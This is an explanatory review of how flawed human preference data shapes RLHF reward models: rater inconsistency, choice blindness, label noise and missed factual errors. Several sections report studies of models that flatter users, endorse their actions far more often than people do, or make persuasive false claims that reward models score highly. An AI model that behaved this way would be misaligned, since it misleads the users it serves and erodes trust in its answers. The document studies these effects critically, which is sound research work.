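### Do inconsistent raters change the verdict?

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* claims that for 18.6% of prompts, filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority's verdict on whether the prompt is harmful. If this happened because people contradicted themselves, it would be a serious problem for safety training.

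Ghafouri and colleagues, however, measured inconsistency by how much each person's scores varied across different prompts on the same theme, such as self-harm. They divided this by the variation they would expect among prompts drawn at random from everything that person had scored. Nobody had to score the same prompt twice. The researchers then split the raters at the median, so the filter removed half of them, and simulated five-person panels voting on each prompt.

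Two hypothetical raters, Anna and Ben, each score five violent prompts and five harmless ones. Anna gives all the violent prompts 100 and all the harmless ones 0. Her scores don't vary within the theme of violence, so her ratio is 0. Ben also gives the harmless prompts 0, but he scores the violent ones 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 depending on how graphic they are, so his ratio is about 0.7. The measure makes Ben look much less consistent, even if both would repeat every score exactly.

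People who score nearly every dangerous prompt close to 100 have little room to look inconsistent. This may help explain why the more consistent half gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. Dividing by each person's overall variation corrects for people who use a narrow part of the scale for everything, but not for people like Anna. Removing the less consistent half may therefore make the panel stricter without making it more reliable.

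The 18.6% is also hard to reconstruct. The detailed results list 17 prompts where the verdict changes when only the more consistent half of raters votes, and 11 where it changes when only the less consistent half does, but they don't show how these counts produce the percentage. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether filtering raters this way gives a better reward model.

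All of this evidence concerns scores, and comparisons may be steadier. Someone might score two answers 87 and 70 on one day and 54 and 40 on another, but still prefer the same answer. Christiano and colleagues reported that people find it easier to be consistent with comparisons than with scores, but the PRISM and PluriHarms analyses don't test this.

Consistency from each rater wouldn't be enough. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another, and practical to a third. Even if each rater's answers were perfectly repeatable, the dataset would mix answers to three different questions.

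### A swapped answer that few people noticed

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether raters would notice if their choice was swapped. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpful-harmless data. After half of the choices, participants saw their chosen answer on a new page and were asked why it was better. On four of these pages, they saw the rejected answer instead, under a heading that identified it as their choice.

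Participants pointed out the swap in only 18 of 200 cases. In the rest, they either didn't notice it or didn't mention it. One participant compared two answers about why people call Lucifer the morning star and chose the one that explained the link with Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

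People often fail to notice when the option they chose is swapped for the one they rejected, which psychologists call choice blindness. In the original experiment, published in 2005, people chose the more attractive of two faces and were sometimes then shown the rejected face as if they had chosen it. They noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time.

These results don't show that the first choice was arbitrary. The swap happened after participants had chosen, and ordinary labelling involves no swap. To object, participants had to remember the wording of an answer that was no longer on the screen and trust their memory over the computer. People can have a good reason for choosing an answer and then forget what it said.

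The written explanations suggest that many participants did remember something. In 69 of the 200 cases, participants didn't object but gave a reason that fitted the answer they had originally chosen. In 42 the reason fitted the swapped answer, and in 71 it was too vague to match either. AI models did most of this sorting, and Wu had the results checked by hand. Asking participants to choose again would test directly whether their choices were arbitrary, but Wu leaves that for future work.

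In those 42 cases, people justified their choice with features of an answer they had just rejected. Wu compares this with an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977), who asked shoppers to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. So when developers ask raters to explain their choices, the raters may not give the actual causes.

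Wu also cites later research in which people who had accepted a swapped face tended to prefer it in subsequent choices. If the same happens with chatbot answers, an interface could create preferences as well as record them, but the 50 participants made no later choices that would test this.

### When scores and comparisons conflict

Lichtenstein and Slovic found that people could favour one gamble when choosing and another when setting a price. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), Bansal, Dang and Grover looked for a similar inconsistency in how people judged a small language model's answers. Some people scored each answer separately from 1 to 7. Others saw the answers in pairs and picked the better one or called them equal. When the researchers converted the scores into winners and ties, the two methods gave different results for 59.4% of 500 pairs.

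Most of these conflicts were mild, with one method producing a winner and the other a tie (45% of all pairs). The methods produced opposite winners for only 14.2% of all pairs, but that is about a third of the pairs for which both produced a winner.

Different people did the two tasks, with 13 in each group, so the experiment can't show that any individual was inconsistent. Some of the conflict must be ordinary disagreement between people, which Bansal and colleagues also measured. They compared one person's choices with the majority view of three others who had done the same task, and gave half a point when only one side called a tie. Agreement was 62.7%, compared with 63.1% between the scores and the comparisons under the same rule.

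Results from the two methods conflicted about as much as answers from different people using the same method. The method may still have an effect, because the researchers combined three people's views for each method, which should have removed some individual errors and raised agreement. But the 59.4% figure by itself is weak evidence that scoring and comparing bring out different preferences.

The results from an AI judge are more informative on this point because the same model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, did both tasks, so differences between people can't explain its conflicts. Among the pairs for which it named a winner both times, it named opposite winners for 38%. This suggests that the method matters, at least for that model.

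The choice between scoring and comparing also affected which system seemed better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and another on its comparisons. They used each to pick the best of 64 answers, and people then judged the picks against answers from an older OpenAI model. When people compared the answers directly, training on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points, and training on scores by 5.3. When people scored each answer separately, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points respectively, so a developer who tested only with scores would see almost no difference between the two systems.

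### How much of the answers raters read

A rater may also fail to repeat a choice because they read different parts of the answers each time. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) tracked what people read before choosing by blurring the text except where they moved the mouse. Their dataset, PreferRead, covers 1,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data. Each of the 300 participants judged ten pairs, and three people judged each pair.

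The raters often decided before reaching the end. They rarely skipped the start of an answer but skipped more as it went on, especially in the answer they rejected. On average, they held the mouse over about 55% of the words in the answers long enough to count as reading them. They probably read more than that, because readers normally pass quickly over words like "a" and "the".

A rater who stops reading early can miss a false claim or dangerous advice at the end of an answer that starts well. Stopping early is still often sensible, since a bad start may be enough to show that an answer is worse. Checking agreement wouldn't reveal the missed errors, because raters who agreed had read about as much of the text as raters who disagreed (58% and 57%).

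Raters went back to something they had already read in 54% of cases, most often the answer they eventually chose. Raters who agreed with each other went back more often, while those who disagreed moved back and forth between the two answers more often and read slightly more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315. De Langis and colleagues interpret the back-and-forth as a sign of indecision. If they are right, reading patterns could help identify choices that people would be unlikely to repeat, but nobody in the study judged a pair twice.

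Uncovering text with a mouse is slower than normal reading, and some people in a pilot study complained about it. Raters may therefore have skipped more than usual, or concentrated harder because they could see only a few words at a time. Their choices look fairly typical, matching the original labels 59% of the time, compared with 56% for Wu's participants and 63% for Anthropic's researchers.

### Tired and stressed raters

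Ten pairs are too few to show what happens after someone has rated answers for hours or weeks. Most evidence from longer projects comes from other kinds of labelling. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or unclear. Chance-corrected agreement between the students fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh.

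The students also became more likely to give the same label several times in a row. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9, with a clear rise for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues think this suggests the students were labelling without much thought. That is plausible, but the change is small. Given the overall mix of labels, a careful person labelling the tweets in random order would average runs of about 1.6. Runs could also get longer if the later batches contained more tweets of one kind.

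The students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was still high, so working faster didn't explain the fall in agreement. The strongest predictor was the time between their labels for the same tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute and 0.65 when more than a day separated the earliest and latest labels. The later batches overlapped with coursework deadlines and the students spread their work over more days, so it's hard to separate the effects of tiredness, a busy schedule and shifting standards.

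A rater who isn't paying attention might always click on the left or always choose the longer answer. Developers can turn left-clicking into random error by shuffling the positions of the answers. Shuffling doesn't correct for always choosing the longer answer, so the reward model will learn to score longer answers higher.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress could do similar damage. Raters who spend their days reading distressing material or work under constant pressure might start to favour emotionally validating answers. Suppose rested raters choose a comforting answer over a blunt one 50% of the time, and stressed raters choose it 70%. If stressed raters make 40% of the choices, the comforting answer wins 58% overall, and the reward model scores it 0.32 higher than the blunt one.

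Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not yet tested this hypothesis, but they set out predictions and a plan for testing them. They note that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who moderate content or label harmful material, with less direct evidence about people who compare chatbots' answers. Some workers may do both jobs for the same contractor and carry the strain from one to the other.

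The question may become more important as tasks get longer, as with the hour-long comparisons for *GDPval*. Existing datasets help little, because they usually don't record how long a rater had been working, when they took a break or what they had read earlier that day. Repeating pairs would be fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add about 5% to the cost of a labelling project.

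## Whether the chosen answer is the one people want

Repeating pairs shows whether a rater is consistent, but someone can choose the same answer every time and still be choosing one they would reject if they knew more. Suppose Maya is angry with her manager and asks a chatbot whether to send the email she has just written. One answer calls the email fair and encourages her to send it. The other suggests waiting until tomorrow, because the manager may not have known about her deadline. Maya picks the first answer. At least four different things could count as what she wants:

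- Her click, which went to the first answer.
- Her stated criteria. If a friend had asked her beforehand what makes good advice, she might have said that it should be honest and consider the other person's side.
- Her informed choice, which is the answer she would pick if she knew the relevant facts, including what the manager knew and how the email would go down.
- Her long-term interest, which is whichever answer leaves her better off, even if she never comes to see it that way.

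A preference comparison records only which answer a person clicked. Developers who train on comparisons assume that the other three usually match that click. Researchers can test this assumption by measuring one of the three separately and checking how often it matches what people chose or rated highly.

### Factual errors in confident answers

Most people would say a good answer has to be true. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested how much truth affects people's ratings. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by four language models. One group of online raters scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A different group marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error.

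Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of information from the prompt lowered it much less. Four kinds of error, including harmful content, had no measurable effect, but each appeared in fewer than 1% of the texts, so the experiment provides little evidence about them.

Raters might not care much about factual errors, or they might not notice them. A second experiment suggests they often don't notice. Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to write in a particular style, such as cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Online raters again marked the errors, and the researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table shows the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

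| Style of answer | Raters found an error | Researchers found an error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Technical language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The raters thought the assertive answers were the most accurate and the cautious ones the least, but the researchers found more errors in the assertive answers. The researchers found wrong answers at about eleven times the raters' rate among assertive answers and less than twice the raters' rate among cautious ones.

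The researchers' figures are rough because 300 answers divided among five styles leaves only about 60 for each. The difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be due to chance, but the difference between 2.2% and 24.6% is much too large for that. However, the researchers knew what they were looking for and acknowledge that their checks were not strictly unbiased.

The raters were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for checking a pair of answers, and median pay across the experiments was a little over £13 an hour. A typical pair therefore probably took less than three minutes, which is enough time to notice a refusal but not to verify a page of instructions.

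Overall quality scores rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), and the cautious answers scored worst. Some of them deserved their low scores. When a prompt asked how to make sloe gin, for example, one cautious answer gave a disclaimer about limited knowledge and then instructions for ordinary gin. The correlation therefore reflects both a reasonable preference for definite, useful answers and a tendency to believe anything that sounds confident.

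### Asking about errors directly

Developers could ask raters about accuracy separately, but first impressions affect those judgements too. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer to a different prompt. The raters rightly called it irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factually accurate, even though they were instructed to judge accuracy regardless of the request. Once they had decided that an answer was bad, they seem to have been more likely to see other faults in it.

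The questions also changed the overall scores. After looking for errors, people gave each answer a quality score. For almost every kind of error, their scores followed the errors they had marked more closely than did the scores of people who had never seen the list. This is a priming effect, in which an earlier task changes what people pay attention to in a later one. It resembles Slovic's constructed preferences, with the list of errors supplying some of the criteria.

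If raters would agree on reflection that accuracy matters, the scores they give after checking an answer for errors are probably closer to their own criteria than scores they give without checking. But a developer can put almost anything on the list of things to check. A form that first asked about warmth and encouragement would presumably shift the scores towards those qualities instead. The list also can't help a rater catch a false statement that they believe.

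Raters gave scores in all of these judgements rather than choosing between answers. They saw two answers at a time, so similar mistakes probably affect comparisons, but the experiment doesn't measure how often raters prefer a false answer to a true one.

### Agreeing with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked at recorded comparisons instead. They took 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data and had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's stated beliefs. They then fitted a model of the raters' choices:

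P(A chosen over B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B does, and 0 if neither does. Each α measures how much that feature affects the choice. This formula predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out data, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same dataset. The features therefore capture much of what is predictable about the choices.

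Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of an answer being chosen, although sounding authoritative was a better predictor in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. With everything else equal, no feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, which corresponds to a score gap of roughly 0.24.

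Effects of this size can still add up. Suppose that agreement, authority and truthfulness each had the maximum effect. An answer that agreed with the user and sounded more authoritative, but was less truthful, would have an advantage of 0.24 + 0.24 − 0.24 = 0.24, and raters would choose it 56% of the time.

Some of this agreement is helpful rather than sycophantic. If a user mentions being vegetarian, an answer with a vegetarian recipe matches their preferences better than one with a chicken recipe and is also the better answer. The feature combines such responsiveness with the repetition of false beliefs, so the analysis doesn't show how much of its effect is harmful. The analysis also uses existing data, so something that GPT-4 didn't label may have influenced the raters.

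Sharma and colleagues ran a more direct test with 266 misconceptions. The easiest included that climate change is a hoax, and the hardest included that the sun looks yellow from space. In each prompt, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. Five raters per pair then chose between an answer that corrected the user with an explanation and one that agreed persuasively. They usually chose the correction, but less often as the misconceptions got harder.

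The raters didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, so wanting their own opinions confirmed can't explain their mistakes. They couldn't look anything up, and the researchers had made the false answers unusually persuasive by generating 4,096 candidates for each and keeping the one a reward model scored highest. The experiment is therefore a hard test of whether non-experts can recognise the truth without help, but it doesn't show how often they reject it in ordinary work.

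### Newer audits of preference data

Researchers have since tried to find out what drives choices in a dataset without listing the features beforehand. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025), GPT-4o read 18,319 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots, and suggested one or more reasons why the visitor preferred one answer. After the researchers merged similar reasons, clarity was a suggested reason in 48% of comparisons, thoroughness in 39%, accuracy in 29%, and concision and relevance in 15% each.

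Fifty online raters looked at some of the pairs and chose the likely reasons from a list. More than 70% of the time, they picked the one GPT-4o had suggested, which shows that the reasons are plausible. But neither GPT-4o nor these raters could ask the original visitors. If a visitor chose a false answer because it sounded confident, an outsider who also believed the answer might attribute the choice to accuracy. People would be happy to give any of the most common reasons, and in Wu's experiment people gave good reasons for answers they had rejected.

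*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) tests proposed reasons for choices by using them to predict those choices. A language model reads some of the comparisons and suggests rules that might explain them, such as "select the more polite output". The method groups similar rules, measures how well each one reproduces the recorded choices, and keeps the best. A second test measures how well the final list of rules predicts choices in unseen comparisons.

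An audit is useful only if it can detect rules that nobody would admit to, so Findeis and colleagues reversed every choice in a public dataset. An AI judge with no rules agreed with 34% of the reversed choices. When the judge followed rules extracted from half of the reversed data, it agreed with 61% of the choices in the other half. The method can detect a preference for worse answers, at least when that preference is present throughout the dataset. Raters may not have used the rule that predicts their choices, since a rule about length and a rule about thoroughness would often pick the same winner.

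### Is longer better?

Length is the easiest of these influences to measure but one of the hardest to interpret. In the Chatbot Arena audit, thoroughness explained about two and a half times as many choices as concision. Hosking and colleagues found that quality scores rose with length until the answers started to repeat themselves. Sharma and colleagues found that concision, one of the 23 features they analysed, moved choices by at most about 6 points in either direction when informativeness and the other features were held constant.

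That last figure is small partly because it leaves out the main reason to prefer longer answers, which is that they contain more. The test with misconceptions included a correction that simply told the user they were wrong. The reward model for Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained partly on human choices, scored the persuasive false answer above this bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher than the false answer, although for the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time. The explanation made the correction longer and also more useful to someone who held the misconception.

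More content also means more chances for error. If each claim has a 3% chance of being wrong, an answer with four claims contains at least one error 11% of the time, and one with ten claims does 26% of the time. The longer answer is just as accurate per claim and gives the reader more than twice as much information. Whether it is better depends on how much harm a single error would do. A reader planning a museum visit might want all ten claims, while one checking a drug dose might want only the four that matter.

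Length was also a common cause of the disagreements between people in *Diverging Preferences*. In the Arena audit, concision mattered most for general knowledge and sport, and thoroughness for politics and food. Vodrahalli and colleagues also ranked chatbots using only the choices they had attributed to concision. GPT-3.5 came first and the generally stronger GPT-4 came third, while PaLM 2 fell from sixth place overall to fourteenth. A developer who penalizes every extra word equally will therefore correct a bias on some prompts and remove useful detail on others.

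### Flattering advice

Researchers can look up the answer to a factual question, but there is no reference answer for advice about a quarrel. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) therefore compared chatbots' advice with people's in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They tested eleven models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, and used an AI judge to decide whether each reply endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

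Their headline result is that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, meaning 49 percentage points. On 3,027 general requests for advice, human replies endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and the models averaged 48 points more, or about 87%. In a chart reproduced on the technology news site The Decoder, the individual models are between 38 and 55 points above the human rate. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the models endorsed the user 51% of the time. The human rate was zero because the researchers had picked posts where the community had ruled against the writer. On statements describing potentially harmful actions, the models' rate was 47%. The headline figure is probably the average of 48, 51 and 47, which is about 49.

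These percentages leave out replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the action. The median model took a clear position on only 885 of the 3,027 general requests. A chatbot that usually hedges but sides with the user when it does take a position would therefore look very sycophantic by this measure. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in an earlier version of the paper that the findings hold when they also count implicit endorsement.

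Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States to find out what people prefer, which the models' behaviour doesn't show. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a Reddit dilemma and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up to do one or the other.

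People who got the endorsing replies rated them 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted the source more and were more willing to use it again. In the live chats, they were also more certain that they had been in the right (by 1.04 points on a seven-point scale) and less willing to repair the relationship (by 0.49 points). These effects were larger in the imagined dilemmas. When participants wrote a message to the other person, 50% of those who had read an endorsing reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read a critical one.

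No participant compared the two kinds of reply, so the experiments don't show directly which one people would choose. The published confidence interval for the live chats allows a rough estimate. If the quality ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the flattered group would have given a higher rating than one from the criticised group about 59% of the time. The preference could be stronger if people saw both replies side by side, because criticism hurts more next to praise, or weaker, because the flattery would be easier to spot.

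The experiments also had no neutral reply. The researchers tried some, but participants often read them as approval. The difference in ratings may therefore come from people liking flattery, disliking criticism or both. This matters to developers because a chatbot that learns to avoid blunt disapproval is less worrying than one that learns to praise everything.

### Ratings after the consequences

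Cheng and colleagues measured ratings and intentions before anyone had acted on the advice. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) collected ratings both before and after people learned the outcome. Each of their 200 online participants had a shopping task, such as buying a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask a chatbot about features that the shop's list didn't show. They decided whether to buy, rated the chatbot from 1 to 5, and then learned whether the product met the requirement. They then rated the chatbot again, and anyone who had bought something could return it.

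Half the participants used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and the other half used one trained on hindsight feedback, which a judge gives after seeing the outcome.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
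| Regret, measured by returns | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the outcome, but more than a point apart afterwards. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, the first rating had no significant correlation with how good the decision was, so collecting more of those ratings wouldn't have revealed the problem.

A rating given before the outcome depends on what the person expects, and the chatbot's answer influences that expectation. In this experiment, a product that failed the requirement was worth −1, and the cheapest one that met it was worth 1. Suppose a buyer requires 8K resolution, and the chatbot falsely claims that a television has it. If the buyer is 90% convinced, the purchase seems to be worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 at the time, but it is actually worth −1. Here the false belief comes from the answer that the person is rating,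 whereas Lang and colleagues' raters went wrong because of what they couldn't see.

Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes harmful, so Liang and colleagues simulated them. A language model played a customer, who was shown whether the purchase met the requirement before choosing between two chatbots' services. The simulation can contain errors, but the chatbot can't raise its reward by making false promises as long as the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what it promised. After training only on shopping, the hindsight chatbot also averaged 50% accuracy on a general test of whether models make things up, compared with 43% for the other chatbot and 44% before either kind of training. Its sycophancy score on the same set of tests hardly changed.

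This is good evidence that immediate ratings can miss what people care about, but the setting made it easy to judge answers in hindsight. The researchers assigned the requirement, and the outcome was a single fact known within minutes. With medical or career advice, the outcome may take years and depend partly on luck. If a treatment works for 90% of patients, one in ten may regret following good advice. The average across many patients would still favour the treatment, but a developer would need to know how a large number of people fared, and most of them will never report back.

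### Potato chips and salad

People can also regret a choice when nobody was misinformed about it. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan describe a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A considerate host might refill the bowl, even though the guest was hoping someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

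They turn this into a model of someone scrolling through posts or videos. The person has an impulsive side, which they call system 1, and a forward-looking side, system 2. After each item, there is a chance q that system 2 still wants to see more. There is also a chance p that the item hooks system 1, in which case the person carries on whether system 2 wants to or not. While system 2 is interested, an item is worth v on average, measured so that spending the same time elsewhere is worth 1. After that, further items are worth nothing. Under these assumptions, for someone who does open the app:

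expected items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)

If v = 1.5 and q = 0.9, a person who never scrolls impulsively views 10 items on average and gains 5. If p rises to 0.8, they view 14 and gain only 1. At p = 0.9, they would view 19 and lose 4. The person can foresee this when deciding with System 2, so they stop opening the app once p passes about 0.83. As p rose, the platform would see sessions get steadily longer until the person suddenly quit.

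Longer sessions can also mean that users are better off. If the platform improved its content so that system 2 itself wanted 14 items, the person would gain 7. The platform couldn't tell this user from the one who views 14 items and gains 1 by session length alone. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that the platform in their model is trying to make users happy, not to exploit them. It goes wrong by assuming that people do what they want to do.

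The model is theoretical and concerns media feeds. Paid raters are asked to stop and judge between two answers, which probably gives system 2 more influence than scrolling does. The argument applies more directly to signals from ordinary use, such as how long people chat, whether they return, or what they upvote. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, analysed 1.17 million answers on Reddit, Quora and the Chinese site Zhihu. Among answers to the same question, those with more votes tended to have more emotional appeal, more memorable wording and slightly less explicit reasoning. Readers may well have enjoyed these answers more, but the votes don't show whether they were better informed afterwards.

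### The charge of paternalism

One objection to this approach is that it is paternalistic. Maya chose the answer that told her to send the email. If a developer ignores her choice because her "real" wishes are different, it puts its own judgement in place of hers, and the developer of a popular chatbot would be doing this to millions of people at once. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly treat the long-run self's preferences as the person's actual ones, but nothing in a person's behaviour proves that they are. Someone who resolves to give up potato chips may be following a passing fashion, and the pleasure of eating them is real.

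The objection's strength depends on whose standard the click fails to meet. It has little force against correcting factual mistakes. The raters who missed errors in confident answers were trying to find them, so pointing the errors out helps them do what they set out to do. John Stuart Mill, who opposed paternalism, made a similar exception in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought it permissible to stop a man from crossing a bridge he doesn't know is unsafe, since the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the danger was only possible, Mill thought the man should usually be warned and then left to decide for himself. Similarly, if an email may backfire, a chatbot can explain why and still help send it.

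The objection doesn't undermine the shopping experiment either, because participants judged for themselves what was good for them. They lowered their own ratings after learning one relevant fact, and many returned what they had bought. However, the researchers had decided what the participants were shopping for.

The experiments on personal conflicts are harder to defend. Their main measure of harm is a drop in people's willingness to apologise or make changes, but some participants may have been right to stand firm. In the imagined dilemmas, Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong, which is a majority opinion and probably an American one. The live chats had no such verdict, and Cheng and colleagues say they deliberately asked for ambiguous situations in which people might change their minds.

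Participants often described the flattering chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest", which supports the researchers' case. Someone who wants comfort after an argument, and knows they are getting it, has made no mistake, but someone who wants an outside opinion and mistakes agreement for one hasn't got what they wanted. Both might choose the same reply, so a developer can't tell from the comparison which kind of user chose it.

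Training on clicks without adjusting them isn't neutral either. Someone has to decide when to ask people, and asking immediately favours how they feel at that moment. The rater is also often a stranger to the user, so training on clicks already substitutes one person's judgement for another's. Developers could reduce the paternalism by letting users say beforehand whether they want support or criticism, and by asking them later whether they were glad of the reply. These two answers may conflict, as when someone asks for blunt criticism and then resents it.

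The objection is strongest when a developer appeals to long-term interests that the person never endorses, even with full information and time to reflect. None of these studies tests such a case. Cheng and colleagues could come closest by contacting their participants some months later, showing them both kinds of reply, and asking which they wish they had received.

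## What wrong labels do to a reward model

In any preference dataset, some of the labels recording which answer won will be wrong by almost any standard, because raters miss factual errors, contradict themselves and skip parts of what they are judging. To find out how much this matters, researchers swap the chosen and rejected answers in some pairs, train a reward model on the result, and compare it with one trained on the original data. They have to treat the original labels as correct, although nobody knows how many were already wrong.

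### Why random flips leave the order alone

Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time, and someone then flips a fifth of all labels at random. A now wins if a vote for A stays as it is or a vote for B flips:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

In general, flipping a share f of the labels turns a win rate of p into

1/2 + (1 − 2f)(p − 1/2)

When a fraction f of the labels is flipped at random, every win rate moves the same proportion of the way towards 50%, and none crosses it unless f is more than a half. Cai and Li (2025) use the same formula in *Users as Annotators* for chatbot users who compare two answers without paying attention. In their terms, flipping a fifth of the labels is equivalent to raters tossing a coin for 40% of pairs and judging the rest properly.

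Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B, but 20% of the labels are flipped at random. A then wins 68% of the comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry model scores it 0.75 above B instead of 1.39. A 95% preference drops to 77%, and its score gap falls from 2.94 to 1.21, so larger gaps shrink more. The flips don't change the ranking, however. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that fitted scores rank answers by their average win rates, and random flips pull all these averages towards 50% in the same proportion.

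Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so with unlimited data random flips would not harm it. Training a policy also depends on the size of the gaps between scores, because it weighs them against the KL penalty. Halving every gap would have the same effect on the policy as halving the optimisation pressure λ, which doubles the weight 1/λ on the KL penalty. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training also slows down when a reward model gives a policy's answers very similar scores, even if it ranks them accurately.

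With limited data, flipped labels can also damage the order in which a reward model ranks answers. If a fraction f of labels is flipped, finding out which of two closely matched answers raters prefer takes about 1/(1 − 2f)² times as many comparisons as it would with no flips. That is 2.8 times as many with 20% of labels flipped, 6 times with 30%, 25 times with 40% and 100 times with 45%. We should therefore expect reward models to tolerate a fair amount of random error and then get worse quickly as it increases.

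### Half the margin, most of the accuracy

Wu tested the effect of wrong labels in the same study that showed how rarely people notice a swapped choice. Wu made five versions of 160,800 training pairs from Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset, with 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels flipped. Wu trained two kinds of reward model on each version, one with 86 million parameters (DeBERTa-v3-base) and one with 2 billion (Gemma-2-2B), and repeated each run from several random starting points. All the models then scored the same 8,552 test pairs, whose labels Wu had not flipped.

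The reward margin is the average amount by which the chosen answer outscores the rejected one. According to a curve fitted to the results, the smaller model's margin halves when 16.3% of labels are wrong, and the larger model's halves at 32.6%. Accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the chosen answer scores higher, fell much more slowly. The table gives the results for the smaller model.

| Labels flipped | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Test pairs with a different winner from the clean model's | Correlation of score with length |
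|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | – | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 11.3% | 0.22 |
| 20% | 2.5 | – | 0.22 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| 50% | 17.4 | 43.7% | 0.15 |

A halved margin is less alarming than it sounds, because simple shrinkage can produce one. By the formula above, flipping 25% of labels halves the gap between two closely matched answers, and flipping about 15% halves the gap for a 95% preference. The smaller model's margin halved at 16.3%, which is within the range that shrinkage would produce. The larger model's margin halved at 32.6%, later than the formula predicts, but that figure is an interpolation because Wu tested no rate between 30% and 50%.

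Accuracy doesn't reflect this shrinkage because a pair counts as correct whether the chosen answer leads by 2 points or by 0.02. The smaller model was both confident and correct on 39% of test pairs when trained on the original labels, and on almost none when half the labels were flipped. Confident mistakes didn't become more common, so the model had become less confident without learning the opposite preferences.

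A small drop in accuracy can also matter more than it seems to. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the smaller model reached only about 67% with the original labels, so a drop of 4.5 points removed about a quarter of its advantage over guessing.

Many changes in the model's choices also cancel out in its overall accuracy. With 10% of labels flipped, the model picked a different winner from the clean model on 11.3% of test pairs. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Two models trained on the same clean labels from different starting points would also disagree on some pairs, so the flipped labels did not cause all of these changes.

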